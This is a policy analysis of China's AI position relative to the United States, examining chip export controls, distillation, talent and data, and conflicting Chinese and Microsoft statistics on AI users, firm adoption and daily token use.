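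Other uses of AI do not depend on this groundwork. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, and a camera can check metal parts for scratches without an accounting system. AI may also make some of the groundwork cheaper. Coding agents can now write software that a small firm could not have afforded to commission. This might let Chinese firms skip renting standard programs, much as many Chinese consumers went from cash to mobile payments without ever owning a credit card. Ding accepts that latecomers can have an advantage, so his theory allows for such jumps.

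Indicators of technology adoption can go out of date quickly. In 2023 Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, citing reports from 2019 and 2020. By 2025, according to *The Economist*, China had more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than almost any rich country. A forecast of the spread of AI-guided machinery based on the older reports would have started from too low an estimate of robot use.

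Surveys of AI use offer a more direct check, but they disagree. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares three of them, including one by Microsoft and one by the consultancy McKinsey. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. The older indicators would also put the United States ahead, though China's larger population would still give it about 150 million users, compared with 58 million in the United States. McKinsey had found almost no difference earlier that year, with 56 percent of respondents in Greater China using AI and 57 percent in North America.

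The McKinsey survey also weakens one of *The Economist*'s points. The magazine cites an earlier McKinsey finding that 19 percent of Chinese people used AI at work, compared with 12 percent of North Americans. In the 2025 survey, 25 percent of respondents in Greater China and 15 percent in North America regularly used AI for work. Another 31 percent in Greater China and 42 percent in North America used it for both work and personal purposes. Adding the two groups gives McKinsey's totals of 56 and 57 percent, so the first group seems to include only people who used AI solely for work. If the earlier figures describe the same group, they leave out everyone who also used AI for personal purposes, and China's apparent lead at work largely disappears.

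*The Economist* also cites an IBM study in which half of Chinese companies used AI, compared with a third of American ones. This is the reverse of what the older indicators predict, but the study measures adoption, not depth of use.

The older indicators are therefore more useful for predicting depth of use than the number of users. The United States has a larger business software market than China and a better cloud ranking, yet it came only 21st in the world in Microsoft's count of AI users in early 2026. A strong business software market evidently does not guarantee a high share of users, and China could reach a high share without one. China's weakness in business software is better evidence that its firms will find it harder to connect AI to their records and routines, although its rise in the diffusion rankings suggests that this handicap may be shrinking.

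## The case that chips keep China in second place

Weak business software limits what Chinese firms can do with AI once they have it. A third group of assessors thinks the supply of advanced chips is an earlier and tighter limit. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave their conclusion in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), saying that the United States leads the world in AI and that China is second and "trailing substantially".

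### From chips to models and users

According to this argument, American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, and controls on chipmaking machines make it hard for China to produce its own. This leaves Chinese companies with less compute, so they train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company short of compute is therefore slower to find out which methods work, even before it trains the finished model.

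According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors on a call in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, while a lack of compute kept Chinese developers at tens of billions. He also blamed the lack of compute for China's gaps in talent and applications. Liang had a reason to tell investors this, since their money could buy compute, but Alibaba and Zhipu have given similar explanations.

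The shortage also limits service to customers. Moonshot, for example, has had trouble meeting demand for Kimi K3. Agents working through long tasks use far more compute than chatbots, and Rhodium expects that spreading them through the economy, as AI Plus requires, will take a massive expansion of China's cloud data centres.

David Feith (2026) makes the strong form of the argument in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate banking committee. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, grants that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government able to mobilise resources, but says compute is likely to be "the decisive factor". He cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap is growing.

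Feith also answers the objection that export controls push China into building its own chip industry. He says China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so its drive for self-reliance did not begin with the chip controls. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls created the drive, but they could still have sped it up.

Feith cites Chinese executives' complaints about compute and the effort Chinese firms put into smuggling as evidence that the controls work. Smuggling shows that firms badly want the chips, but it also gets the chips to them, and Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute through 2025. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, which the controls did not cover when he testified. He wants Congress to close both routes, because he thinks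 the American lead will last only if policy protects it.

*Full Stack* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, follows the same reasoning but expects export controls to have less effect. It says that weaker and scarcer chips force Chinese companies to ration compute, and to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. By June 2025, developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. But RAND also lists ways around the controls, including stockpiles and overseas data centres, and thinks the controls will probably strengthen parts of China's chip industry. It concludes that they can slow China's AI but are unlikely to halt it.

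RAND concludes that China will probably remain "at least a close second place" behind the United States, because its AI industry benefits from both private competition and state investment. The phrase "at least" allows for China catching up. RAND and Bessent both rank China second but disagree about how far behind it is. RAND was writing a year before Bessent, when it saw Chinese models closing the gap.

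### Whether Chinese laboratories can make up for missing chips

Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than their compute alone would suggest. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening chip controls. If compute were decisive, one would expect the gap to have widened. Other estimates of the current gap are larger.

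Epoch AI examines three ways a company could compete with rivals that have ten times its compute: inventing better methods faster, copying the rivals' methods, or training on the output of their models. Epoch AI doubts that invention favours companies with little compute, because testing new methods takes compute and some inventions bring larger gains in larger models. Copying helps, but rivals can copy back, and even a perfectly copied method requires a new training run, during which the leaders continue to improve.

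The third way, usually called distillation, is the most promising. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model improves by trial and error, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that trains on the resulting models' outputs can skip much of that computation. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

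Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't remove it. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. It estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months on past trends, and that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for the Institute for Progress, so the two estimates may not be independent.

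One answer to the Asia Society, based on these estimates, is that Chinese models may have stayed close to American ones because their developers borrowed from American models and used American chips. In that case, the chip shortage is real but partly hidden. The evidence for large-scale distillation comes largely from Anthropic and other American companies that compete with the Chinese laboratories, and several of those laboratories deny relying on distillation.

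Distillation may also explain why China would stay second. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased his reasoning as that copying Anthropic's model, Claude, can keep closing the gap but makes it difficult to surpass the original. *The Information*, an American technology publication, reported a different motive, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

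A partial test began in late 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases for lack of chips, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months. This fits the chip argument better than the Asia Society's. But American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation at about the same time, so either measure could be the cause if the gap widens.

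### Qian on talent and data

In a December 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, asks whether the United States could slow its AI development without losing its lead. She examines the advantages Americans often credit to China. She argues that China's talent and data would do little for its frontier progress during such a slowdown, and that cheap electricity cannot replace missing chips.

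On talent, Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The figure comes from a Carnegie Endowment study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which found that ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three had gone elsewhere. The study started from 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a proxy for origin.

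The study is good evidence that the United States keeps the researchers it already has, but it cannot show how many now choose to move there. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more researchers are staying in China. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the top researchers sampled from the 2019 conference and 28 percent of those from 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent.

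A head count can also understate the importance of a few departures. One of the ten who moved to China, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot. Qian's description of the flow of talent as one-way, from China to the United States, is roughly true of the numbers but leaves out people like Yang.

Qian adds that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries. Epoch AI finds a smaller difference among early-career researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, adjusted for purchasing power. DeepSeek's small staff also supports Qian's conclusion, because if so few people can build models near the frontier, China's huge supply of engineers is probably not what its laboratories most need.

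On data, Qian separates two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of general text. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their users' posts, so Chinese and American laboratories mostly train their models on the same Western internet. In post-training, developers use specialised data and practice tasks to teach the model particular skills. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and projects that it will take 55 percent by late 2026. Raw data is of little use at this stage, and Qian says China's industry for producing specialised data is still young.

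Her argument weakens the claim that surveillance records or a large population will give China better frontier models. It applies less to Ngor Luong's physical loop, because a factory's own images are specialised data for the task its model performs.

China's other strengths could matter more if the chip shortage ended. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* calls compute China's one giant constraint and says that without this constraint the country would have almost every other advantage, including electricity, researchers and coordinated efforts to spread AI. Qian's conclusion applies only to a limited period in which chips remain scarce, so the two views are compatible.

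### Rhodium's eight layers

In an August 2026 study, Rhodium Group objects to the confidence that often accompanies the chip argument. It describes a belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" a lasting advantage through chip design, cloud computing and frontier models, and calls this hubris. To test the belief, Rhodium divides the technology behind AI into eight layers and converts market shares in each into scores from 0 to 4. It scores the United States separately from a group of allies that includes the rest of the G7, the European Union, South Korea and Taiwan.

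| Layer | What Rhodium compares | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | Refined minerals, magnets, batteries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | Electricity available for data centres | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | Chipmaking equipment, materials, fabrication | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Data-centre capacity and investment | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
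| AI models | Performance and adoption | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | Mobile networks, data transport, undersea cables | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | Smartphones, PCs, drones, industrial robots | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | Social media, AI products, business software | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Rhodium judges China dominant in raw materials and devices, and ahead in energy. It judges the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and applications, and slightly ahead in connectivity. It rates the two sides even in AI models.

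The American lead in semiconductors lasts only while other countries cooperate. In Rhodium's semiconductor scores, the United States on its own is barely ahead of China, while its allies score 2.5. The American score is low partly because Rhodium averages equipment, materials and fabrication, which leaves out chip design, where Nvidia is strong. But Nvidia needs foreign factories to make its chips, and those factories need Dutch and Japanese machines.

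China's slightly higher score for models reflects adoption as well as capability, so reading it as a measure of capability alone would overstate China's position. Chinese developers accounted for 41 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 31 percent for American developers. But Rhodium itself says that American companies have built every model to advance the frontier since 2023.

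Market share is also a poor measure of how much damage a country could do by withholding a product. Rhodium's best example is germanium, a metal that producers recover in tiny amounts from zinc. It is essential for the cores of fibre-optic cables, which AI data centres use in great quantities, and China controls about 79 percent of its production. A germanium shortage could therefore delay data centres even if they use American chips. Tesla's Optimus robot also depends on Chinese parts, and Morgan Stanley estimates that replacing them would raise the robot's cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

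These examples are good evidence that an American lead is not guaranteed. They are weaker evidence that China leads in using AI, because Rhodium's index covers the supply of technology, and a country can assemble most of the world's laptops while its own offices use little AI.

Rhodium also accepts most of the chip argument. It calls limited access to advanced compute the most significant constraint on Chinese developers, and wants Washington to close the gaps in the controls. It does not think the controls can stop China's chip industry from advancing, but would use them to preserve a lead in total compute as that industry improves, while the allies find other sources of raw materials. Feith likewise warns that keeping the lead will take effort, so he and Rhodium are closer on policy than the word "hubris" suggests.

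### Frontier capability or wide use

The deeper disagreement is whether national AI capacity depends more on having the most capable models or on using good ones widely. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) ranks model intelligence as the most important of four areas of competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political stability. Anthropic sells frontier models and lobbies for tighter controls on China, so the ranking suits its interests. But *2028* concedes that China could make up for having weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster and more effectively.

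Cybersecurity is the best argument for giving frontier models priority over wide deployment. Rhodium discusses Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Until Chinese models catch up, Chinese defenders cannot repair the flaws that only Mythos can find. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese security company 360, calls this "one-way transparency". A small team with the best model can gain such an advantage, and wide use of a slightly weaker model in offices would not offset it.

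For productivity, however, Jeffrey Ding's theory holds that the large gains come from wide use. Having the best models would still matter more if they greatly sped up the development of their successors. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected this effect to become important within a few years, and warned that it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Rhodium thinks models may instead become interchangeable, since companies can switch between them easily. In that case, it expects more of the value to go to suppliers of the devices, networks and applications around them.

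Chips would still matter in that case. A shortage would least affect the small factory models in Luong's physical loop and most affect agents that run for hours in a data centre. China's prospects as a deployer therefore depend partly on which of these its firms and public services end up needing.

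## How many people and firms in China use AI

Published counts of China's AI users differ by hundreds of millions of people. According to an official Chinese survey, 602 million people in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the same period implies about 160 million. Official figures for the share of firms using AI range from just over 30 percent to more than 80 percent. Most of these gaps arise because the sources cover different groups and define use differently.

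### The official count of users

CNNIC, the official body that surveys internet users, publishes its results twice a year. Its figures for generative AI show very fast growth.

| Date | Users | Share of China's population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| Mid-2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% |

The shares up to December 2025 come from CNNIC's 57th statistical report on China's internet development, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). Global Times (2026) reported the mid-2026 figures from a separate study by an institute under CNNIC.

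China gained 266 million AI users in the first half of 2025, its largest jump. DeepSeek released its R1 model that January. Microsoft's researchers, using computer records instead of interviews, also found that China's share of AI users more than doubled after the release. The two sources give different levels of use, but the timing matches, which is good evidence that the surge was real.

CNNIC's interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers in all 31 provinces of mainland China and question residents aged six and over. Statisticians weight the answers to match each province's population. CNNIC puts the maximum sampling error for measures such as the share of people online at 0.64 percentage points, which is too small to explain a rise of 25 points in a year. But this margin does not cover other errors, such as those that arise if people who answer calls from strangers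 differ from people who don't. CNNIC gives no response rate in its account of the method.

This survey counts as a user anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months, so someone who tried a phone's assistant once in August would still be a user in December. Among users, 86.0 percent had used a dedicated AI app, 41.4 percent an assistant built into a phone or other mobile device, and 22.8 percent an AI feature inside another mobile app. CNNIC's director, Liu Yulin, said the growth to June 2025 showed a shift from trial use to everyday application, according to Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025), but a count of people who used AI at least once in six months cannot show such a shift.

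The mid-2026 figure needs some caution because the newer study seems to combine a new count of users with some older survey answers. Global Times also lists shares for four uses of generative AI, and all four match CNNIC's December 2025 results to the decimal place.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The 42.8 percent adoption rate for December 2025 is 602 million users divided by China's whole population, including children under six, whom CNNIC does not interview. CNNIC's figures imply that there are about 63 million of these children. Without them, the rate is about 44.9 percent. Among China's 1.125 billion internet users, it is 53.5 percent. All three percentages are correct, so a writer can make Chinese adoption look higher or lower by choosing among them.

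CNNIC calls its measure 普及率, the term the State Council uses for the AI Plus targets, and English translations of CNNIC's measure vary too. Xinhua translated it as "user penetration rate" in *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) and as "adoption rate" in *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

The choice of age group matters even more. CNNIC publishes the age mix of AI users and of internet users, and dividing the first by the second gives a rough rate of AI use for each group.

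| Age | Approximate share of internet users who used generative AI, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 6–19 | 78% |
| 20–29 | 89% |
| 30–39 | 64% |
| 40–49 | 50% |
| 50–59 | 28% |
| 60 and over | 18% |

Nearly nine in ten internet users in their twenties had used generative AI, compared with fewer than one in five of those aged 60 or over. Students made up 30.1 percent of all users and factory workers 1.3 percent. The share of users aged 40 and over rose from about a quarter to 30.3 percent in the second half of 2025.

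### Comparing China with the United States

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found in 2025 that 54.6 percent of working-age adults in the United States used generative AI. The newsletter *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (China Innovation Watch, 2026) compares this figure with CNNIC's 42.8 percent and concludes that China is behind.

The comparison is unfair to China, because the Chinese figure includes young children and retired people and the American one does not. Using the figure for Chinese internet users, 53.5 percent, would make the two countries look almost equal, but it would favor China, because it leaves out the fifth of the population that is offline, while the American figure is a share of all working-age adults.

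Of the 602 million generative AI users CNNIC reported, about 412 million were aged 20 to 59. Microsoft's figures imply that China has roughly 975 million people aged 15 to 64, the usual definition of working age. At least 42 percent of them had therefore used generative AI, even without counting users under 20 or over 59. If about a third of the users under 20 were 15 or older, the share rises to almost half.

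That is close to the American figure. The remaining gap is too small to rank the two countries, because the surveys asked different questions and the estimate for China depends on a guess about teenagers.

China has far more AI users than the United States. About 120 million working-age people in the United States use AI, which is 54.6 percent of about 220 million. China had more than three times as many users between the ages of 20 and 59 alone.

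### Why Microsoft's figure is so much lower

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share of working-age people using generative AI in the second half of 2025 at 16.3 percent in China and 28.3 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure was 16.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft's next update, published in September 2026, put the world average at 18.8 percent, according to EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), but neither EFE nor IT之家 gave a new figure for China.

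Microsoft's estimate of the share of people in China who use AI hardly changed in early 2026, while CNNIC's count of users grew by about 100 million in the first half of that year.

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft makes its estimates. The basic formula is:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

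The first term comes mainly from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to send Microsoft diagnostic data, which Microsoft checks for visits to a fixed list of AI services. The second term adjusts for people who have no PC or tablet. The third extends the result to phones, using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. Microsoft then subtracts an estimate of the people who use AI on both kinds of device, to avoid counting them twice.

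Misra and colleagues describe no correction for Chinese services. Their list of AI services has 19 entries, including DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. It omits ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, and Moonshot's Kimi. A person who uses only Doubao is therefore counted as not using AI. Microsoft may have extended the list since 2025.

An invented example shows how much a missing service can matter. Suppose that 20 percent of Windows users in a country visit a listed service, and that adjusting for device ownership halves this to a desktop estimate of 10 percent. If phones and desktops carry equal web traffic, the phone estimate is also 10 percent. After subtracting an overlap of 1 percentage point, Microsoft would report 19 percent. If another 20 percent of Windows users visit only a chatbot that is not on the list, Microsoft would still report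 19 percent, although counting that chatbot would give 36 percent.

Microsoft's estimate probably also misses some AI use on phones. Almost all Chinese internet users go online by phone, while only about a third use a desktop computer and about a third use a laptop. Microsoft assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their web browsing. If Chinese users prefer AI apps on their phones, as CNNIC's survey suggests, this assumption makes the estimate too low.

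For countries where few Windows users share their data, Microsoft mixes the local result with the global average. If a country's consent rate is half the average rate, the local result and the global average each make up half of the estimate. This makes the estimate more stable, but it cannot account for visits to services that Microsoft does not track.

Misra and colleagues also give two figures for China in the same paper. They list the share as 15.4 percent in a table but write in the text that it had reached 20 percent, or more than 195 million people. The figures probably differ because the table averages data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's release, while the higher figure is a three-month average from the end of the period. But Microsoft's figure for the second half of 2025, 16.3 percent, is also below 20 percent, so either use fell or the averaging method greatly affects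 the result.

Microsoft also gives DeepSeek an 89 percent market share in China. If that figure comes from the same list of services, it is DeepSeek's share among the few Chinese chatbots that Microsoft tracks, not its share of the whole Chinese market.

Microsoft and CNNIC also define AI use differently. Microsoft's measure excludes AI features built into other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), whereas CNNIC counts people who use such features on their phones.

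Microsoft's figure is also low for the United States, where the St. Louis Fed's survey result of 54.6 percent is almost twice Microsoft's 28.3 percent. In China, the survey result for working-age people is at least 2.6 times Microsoft's. Part of the gap in China therefore seems to come from a general difference between asking people and tracking computers. The rest probably reflects Chinese apps and phones that Microsoft cannot track.

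CNNIC's figures are a better guide than Microsoft's to how many Chinese people have used generative AI, although CNNIC's definition includes very light use. Microsoft's data are weak evidence for the claim, found in several American assessments of China, that Chinese people use AI at only about half the American rate.

### Three official figures for firms

Chinese officials and official reports use three main figures for AI in business.

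| Figure | Origin | Share of what | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | NDRC | "Key industries" | Not defined |
| Over 30% | MIIT | Manufacturers above designated size | "AI technologies", not defined |
| 47.5%, up from 9.6% in 2024 | IDC | Industrial enterprises | Large models and agents |

The highest figure for AI use comes from an official of the NDRC, the planning agency, who told a press conference that AI's penetration rate in key industries had passed 80 percent. An opinion article in Global Times repeats the figure, citing the state broadcaster. The writer does not list the key industries or explain whether the 80 percent refers to industries, firms, factories or something else.

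The article's main example does little to clarify what counts as AI. It describes a company in Guizhou that used to take at least a week to supply dental prostheses and can now make them the same day, thanks to digital manufacturing and "intelligent 3D printing". Much of this improvement could come from digital scans and faster printers rather than AI.

The lowest figure has the most clearly defined denominator. Wei Wei, who heads the science and technology department at the industry ministry (MIIT), said at an industry conference in late 2026 that more than 30 percent of manufacturers above designated size had adopted AI, according to Global Times (2026). This category covers manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), so the figure leaves out most of the country's small workshops. CNNIC counts 64.69 million small and medium-sized businesses in China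 across all sectors, 73.6 percent of them micro-businesses. Smaller firms usually have less money and fewer technical staff, so the share for all manufacturers is probably below 30 percent.

The third figure comes from IDC, an American market research company. CNNIC reports that the share of Chinese industrial enterprises using large models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. It cites IDC survey data on an NDRC web page dated 29 August 2025, so the 2025 figure covers at most the first eight months of that year. CNNIC does not say how many firms IDC surveyed, how large they were, or whether a small trial counted as use.

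China Innovation Watch takes the increase as a sign that Chinese factories are moving from pilot projects to production faster than firms elsewhere. The figure supports that conclusion only if IDC separated pilots from production. The newsletter also cites a McKinsey survey in which 88 percent of organisations worldwide used AI in at least one part of their business. McKinsey surveyed a different mix of firms and asked about all kinds of AI, so its much higher figure does not show that China is far behind.

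IDC's figure is also hard to reconcile with MIIT's. Every firm that uses a large model uses AI, so MIIT's broader measure should give a higher share than IDC's, but its share is much lower, even though it dates from more than a year later. The inclusion of mines and utilities in Chinese industrial statistics cannot explain the gap, because the great majority of industrial firms are manufacturers. IDC may have surveyed larger and more digitised firms, or MIIT may require more than a trial before it counts a firm as an adopter. Until both publish their definitions, MIIT's "over 30 percent" is the safer figure for larger manufacturers, because MIIT at least specifies that group.

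### How 80 percent and 30 percent can both be true

The NDRC and MIIT figures do not necessarily conflict. Consider a hypothetical country that has ten industries with 100 firms each. In each of four industries, 60 firms use AI. In each of another four, 15 do, and in the last two, none do. An official could say that AI's penetration rate is 80 percent because it has reached eight of the ten industries, even though only 30 percent of firms (300 of 1,000) use it.

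If only one firm in each of the eight industries used AI, the industry figure could still be 80 percent, but the share of firms using AI would be 0.8 percent. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the number of adopters from a penetration rate for industries, unless the official also says how many firms in an industry must use AI before it counts.

An official could also reach 80 percent by measuring the adopters' share of the country's output, if the 300 adopters were the largest firms. Another way is to count the share of tasks in which at least one firm uses AI. CNNIC, for example, reports that AI has reached more than 70 percent of business scenarios in China's "pilot" factories, the top grade in an official ranking of smart factories. Only 15 factories had reached that grade by 2025. The figure measures the range of AI uses in those factories, not how many ordinary factories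 use AI.

The NDRC may have used any of these measures or a different one. Its figure shows that officials consider AI widespread in the industries they care about most, but it should not appear in international comparisons of how many firms use AI.

### Evidence from outside the government

There is much less independent evidence about Chinese firms than the official figures suggest. Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* that surveys of firms are small and that researchers often use company documents instead. They studied firms listed on China's domestic stock markets from 2007 to 2023, excluding finance, software and research companies, and searched annual reports and patents for 72 terms related to AI.

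By 2020–21, before ChatGPT appeared, about half of the companies showed some sign of AI activity, a higher share than MIIT gave for larger manufacturers in 2026. This is partly because listed companies are bigger and richer than most, and partly because the definition was broad. The search terms included "big data analytics" and "Internet of Things", so a company that had connected sensors to its machines could count even if it used no AI. A mention in an annual report may also describe a plan rather than actual use.

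CNNIC's survey found that 13.9 percent of employed internet users had work related to AI in December 2025, 3.1 points more than six months earlier. This is a rough check on estimates of how many firms use AI. The share of firms could be much higher, because a company with 1,000 employees can count as an adopter when ten of them use AI. But "related to AI" could cover both a programmer who builds models and a clerk who uses a chatbot.

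The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its results tend to be low because the sample includes many small firms and two weeks is a short period. MIIT counts only larger manufacturers, so comparing the two figures would make AI use in China look higher relative to the US than it is. For a fair comparison, firms of the same size in the same industries would have to answer the same question about the same length of time.

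### Why firms and officials may overstate AI use

Chinese firms can benefit from appearing to use AI. Rech and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that policy incentives have shaped adoption in China as much as the expected return on investment. They warn that pressure from officials can lead firms to use AI just enough to satisfy them, or to relabel existing work as AI.

The clearest evidence concerns patents. China's 2017 AI plan, together with provincial subsidies and targets, gave firms strong reasons to apply for AI patents. Rech and colleagues found a rise in 2019–20, which fits the usual delay of about 18 months before a patent application becomes public. Most were invention patents, which earned significantly higher subsidies than simpler types. Firms responded to the reward, but the pattern doesn't show how many of the inventions were useful.

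Similar incentives probably affect reports of AI use. China's ranking of smart factories has four grades, and by 2025 more than 35,000 factories had reached the lowest. A manager who wants a higher grade has a reason to describe ordinary automation as AI. Local officials have little reason to object, since a higher adoption figure helps them show progress on AI Plus. The United States Studies Centre says the policy's short deadline pushes institutions to start AI projects quickly, and that regions can adapt the policy to their own conditions. Two provinces could therefore report the same adoption rate while counting different things as AI use.

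Company reports still contain some real information despite these incentives. Rech and colleagues found that adding AI terms and patents to ordinary accounting data improved forecasts of which firms would get into financial trouble. Financially healthy firms also scored higher on every AI measure. The information may be more about the firms' finances than their technology, however, because a profitable company can better afford both AI projects and patent lawyers.

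The same incentives affect CNNIC's count of individual users less, because a person answering a telephone survey gains nothing by claiming to use a chatbot. CNNIC belongs to the government that set the targets, but it publishes its definition and describes its method. The NDRC and MIIT figures were made public without either.

### Why the 70 percent target cannot yet be checked

The State Council has not said what its 70 percent target for 2027 is a share of, or whether it applies to intelligent terminals, agents and other applications separately or combined.

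How close China is to the target depends on what the target measures. More than 50 percent of the population used generative AI by mid-2026. That share has recently grown by about seven percentage points every six months, so it could reach roughly 70 percent by the end of 2027. The NDRC's figure for the share of key industries that AI has reached is already above the target, while the share of larger manufacturers that use AI is less than half of it.

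The 70 percent target can also be read in different ways for devices, because wearables and smart-home products count as intelligent terminals too. In December 2025, 26.9 percent of internet users went online with a wearable device and 20.8 percent with a smart-home device. If each type of product must reach 70 percent on its own, the target is far from being met. If owning any one of them is enough, China could meet it mostly through ordinary sales of AI smartphones, because almost every internet user in China has a phone and will eventually replace it. That would be possible even if many of the owners never used the AI features.

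## How deeply AI is built into Chinese work

Analysts use indirect signs to judge how much Chinese work relies on AI, because counts of users do not show this. They look at the tasks people give to AI, the amount of data that models process, the links between AI and an organisation's other software, the machines in factories, and changes in output per worker. All of these can change for reasons other than deeper use of AI at work.

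### What people use AI for

In a 2026 study by an institute under CNNIC, 76 percent of generative AI users in China asked it questions, according to Global Times. Smaller shares used it for images and video (47.8 percent), text (37.6 percent), and work summaries, meeting minutes or slides (32.5 percent). Only 10.8 percent reportedly used it to generate code.

In *Students, SMEs fuel surge in AI usage*, Cao (2026) reports that 457 million of the 602 million people using AI in December 2025 asked it questions. A similar calculation gives about 196 million who used it for summaries, minutes or slides, though many may have done so only rarely. Few of the 602 million write software for a living, so the low share who used AI for code does not mean that programmers avoid it.

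A survey by the American data company S&P Global (2026) suggests somewhat more office use. It found that 49 percent of AI users in China used AI to research topics or ask general questions, and 48 percent used it to write or edit emails or CVs. The share using AI for emails or CVs was 25 percent in South Korea and 64 percent in India. People also write emails and CVs outside work, so the 48 percent figure is an upper limit on the share of Chinese users who use AI for these tasks at work.

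CNNIC's best evidence of deeper use is how often people open AI apps. Visits to general AI assistants and to AI office tools more than doubled in the year to mid-2026, while the number of users grew by about 36 percent, from 515 million to just over 700 million. The average user therefore opened these apps roughly one and a half times as often as a year earlier, though some of the added use will have been for homework and holiday planning rather than for work.

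### What token totals measure

Chinese officials prefer a different measure, the number of tokens that AI models process each day. The National Data Administration's latest figure for the country is over 140 trillion a day, for March 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* that the agency's head, Liu Liehong, announced the figure at a forum in Beijing, and that no independent data was available to verify it. A government research academy was still using the figure in November, according to *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (Global Times, 2026).

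Two higher figures for June 2026 conflict. CCID, a research institute under MIIT, gives over 175 trillion tokens a day, while the state broadcaster gives over 500 trillion. Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* repeats the broadcaster's figure without saying who counted the tokens.

| Date | Tokens a day | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
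| Early 2025 | Over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | Over 175 trillion | CCID |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | State broadcaster |

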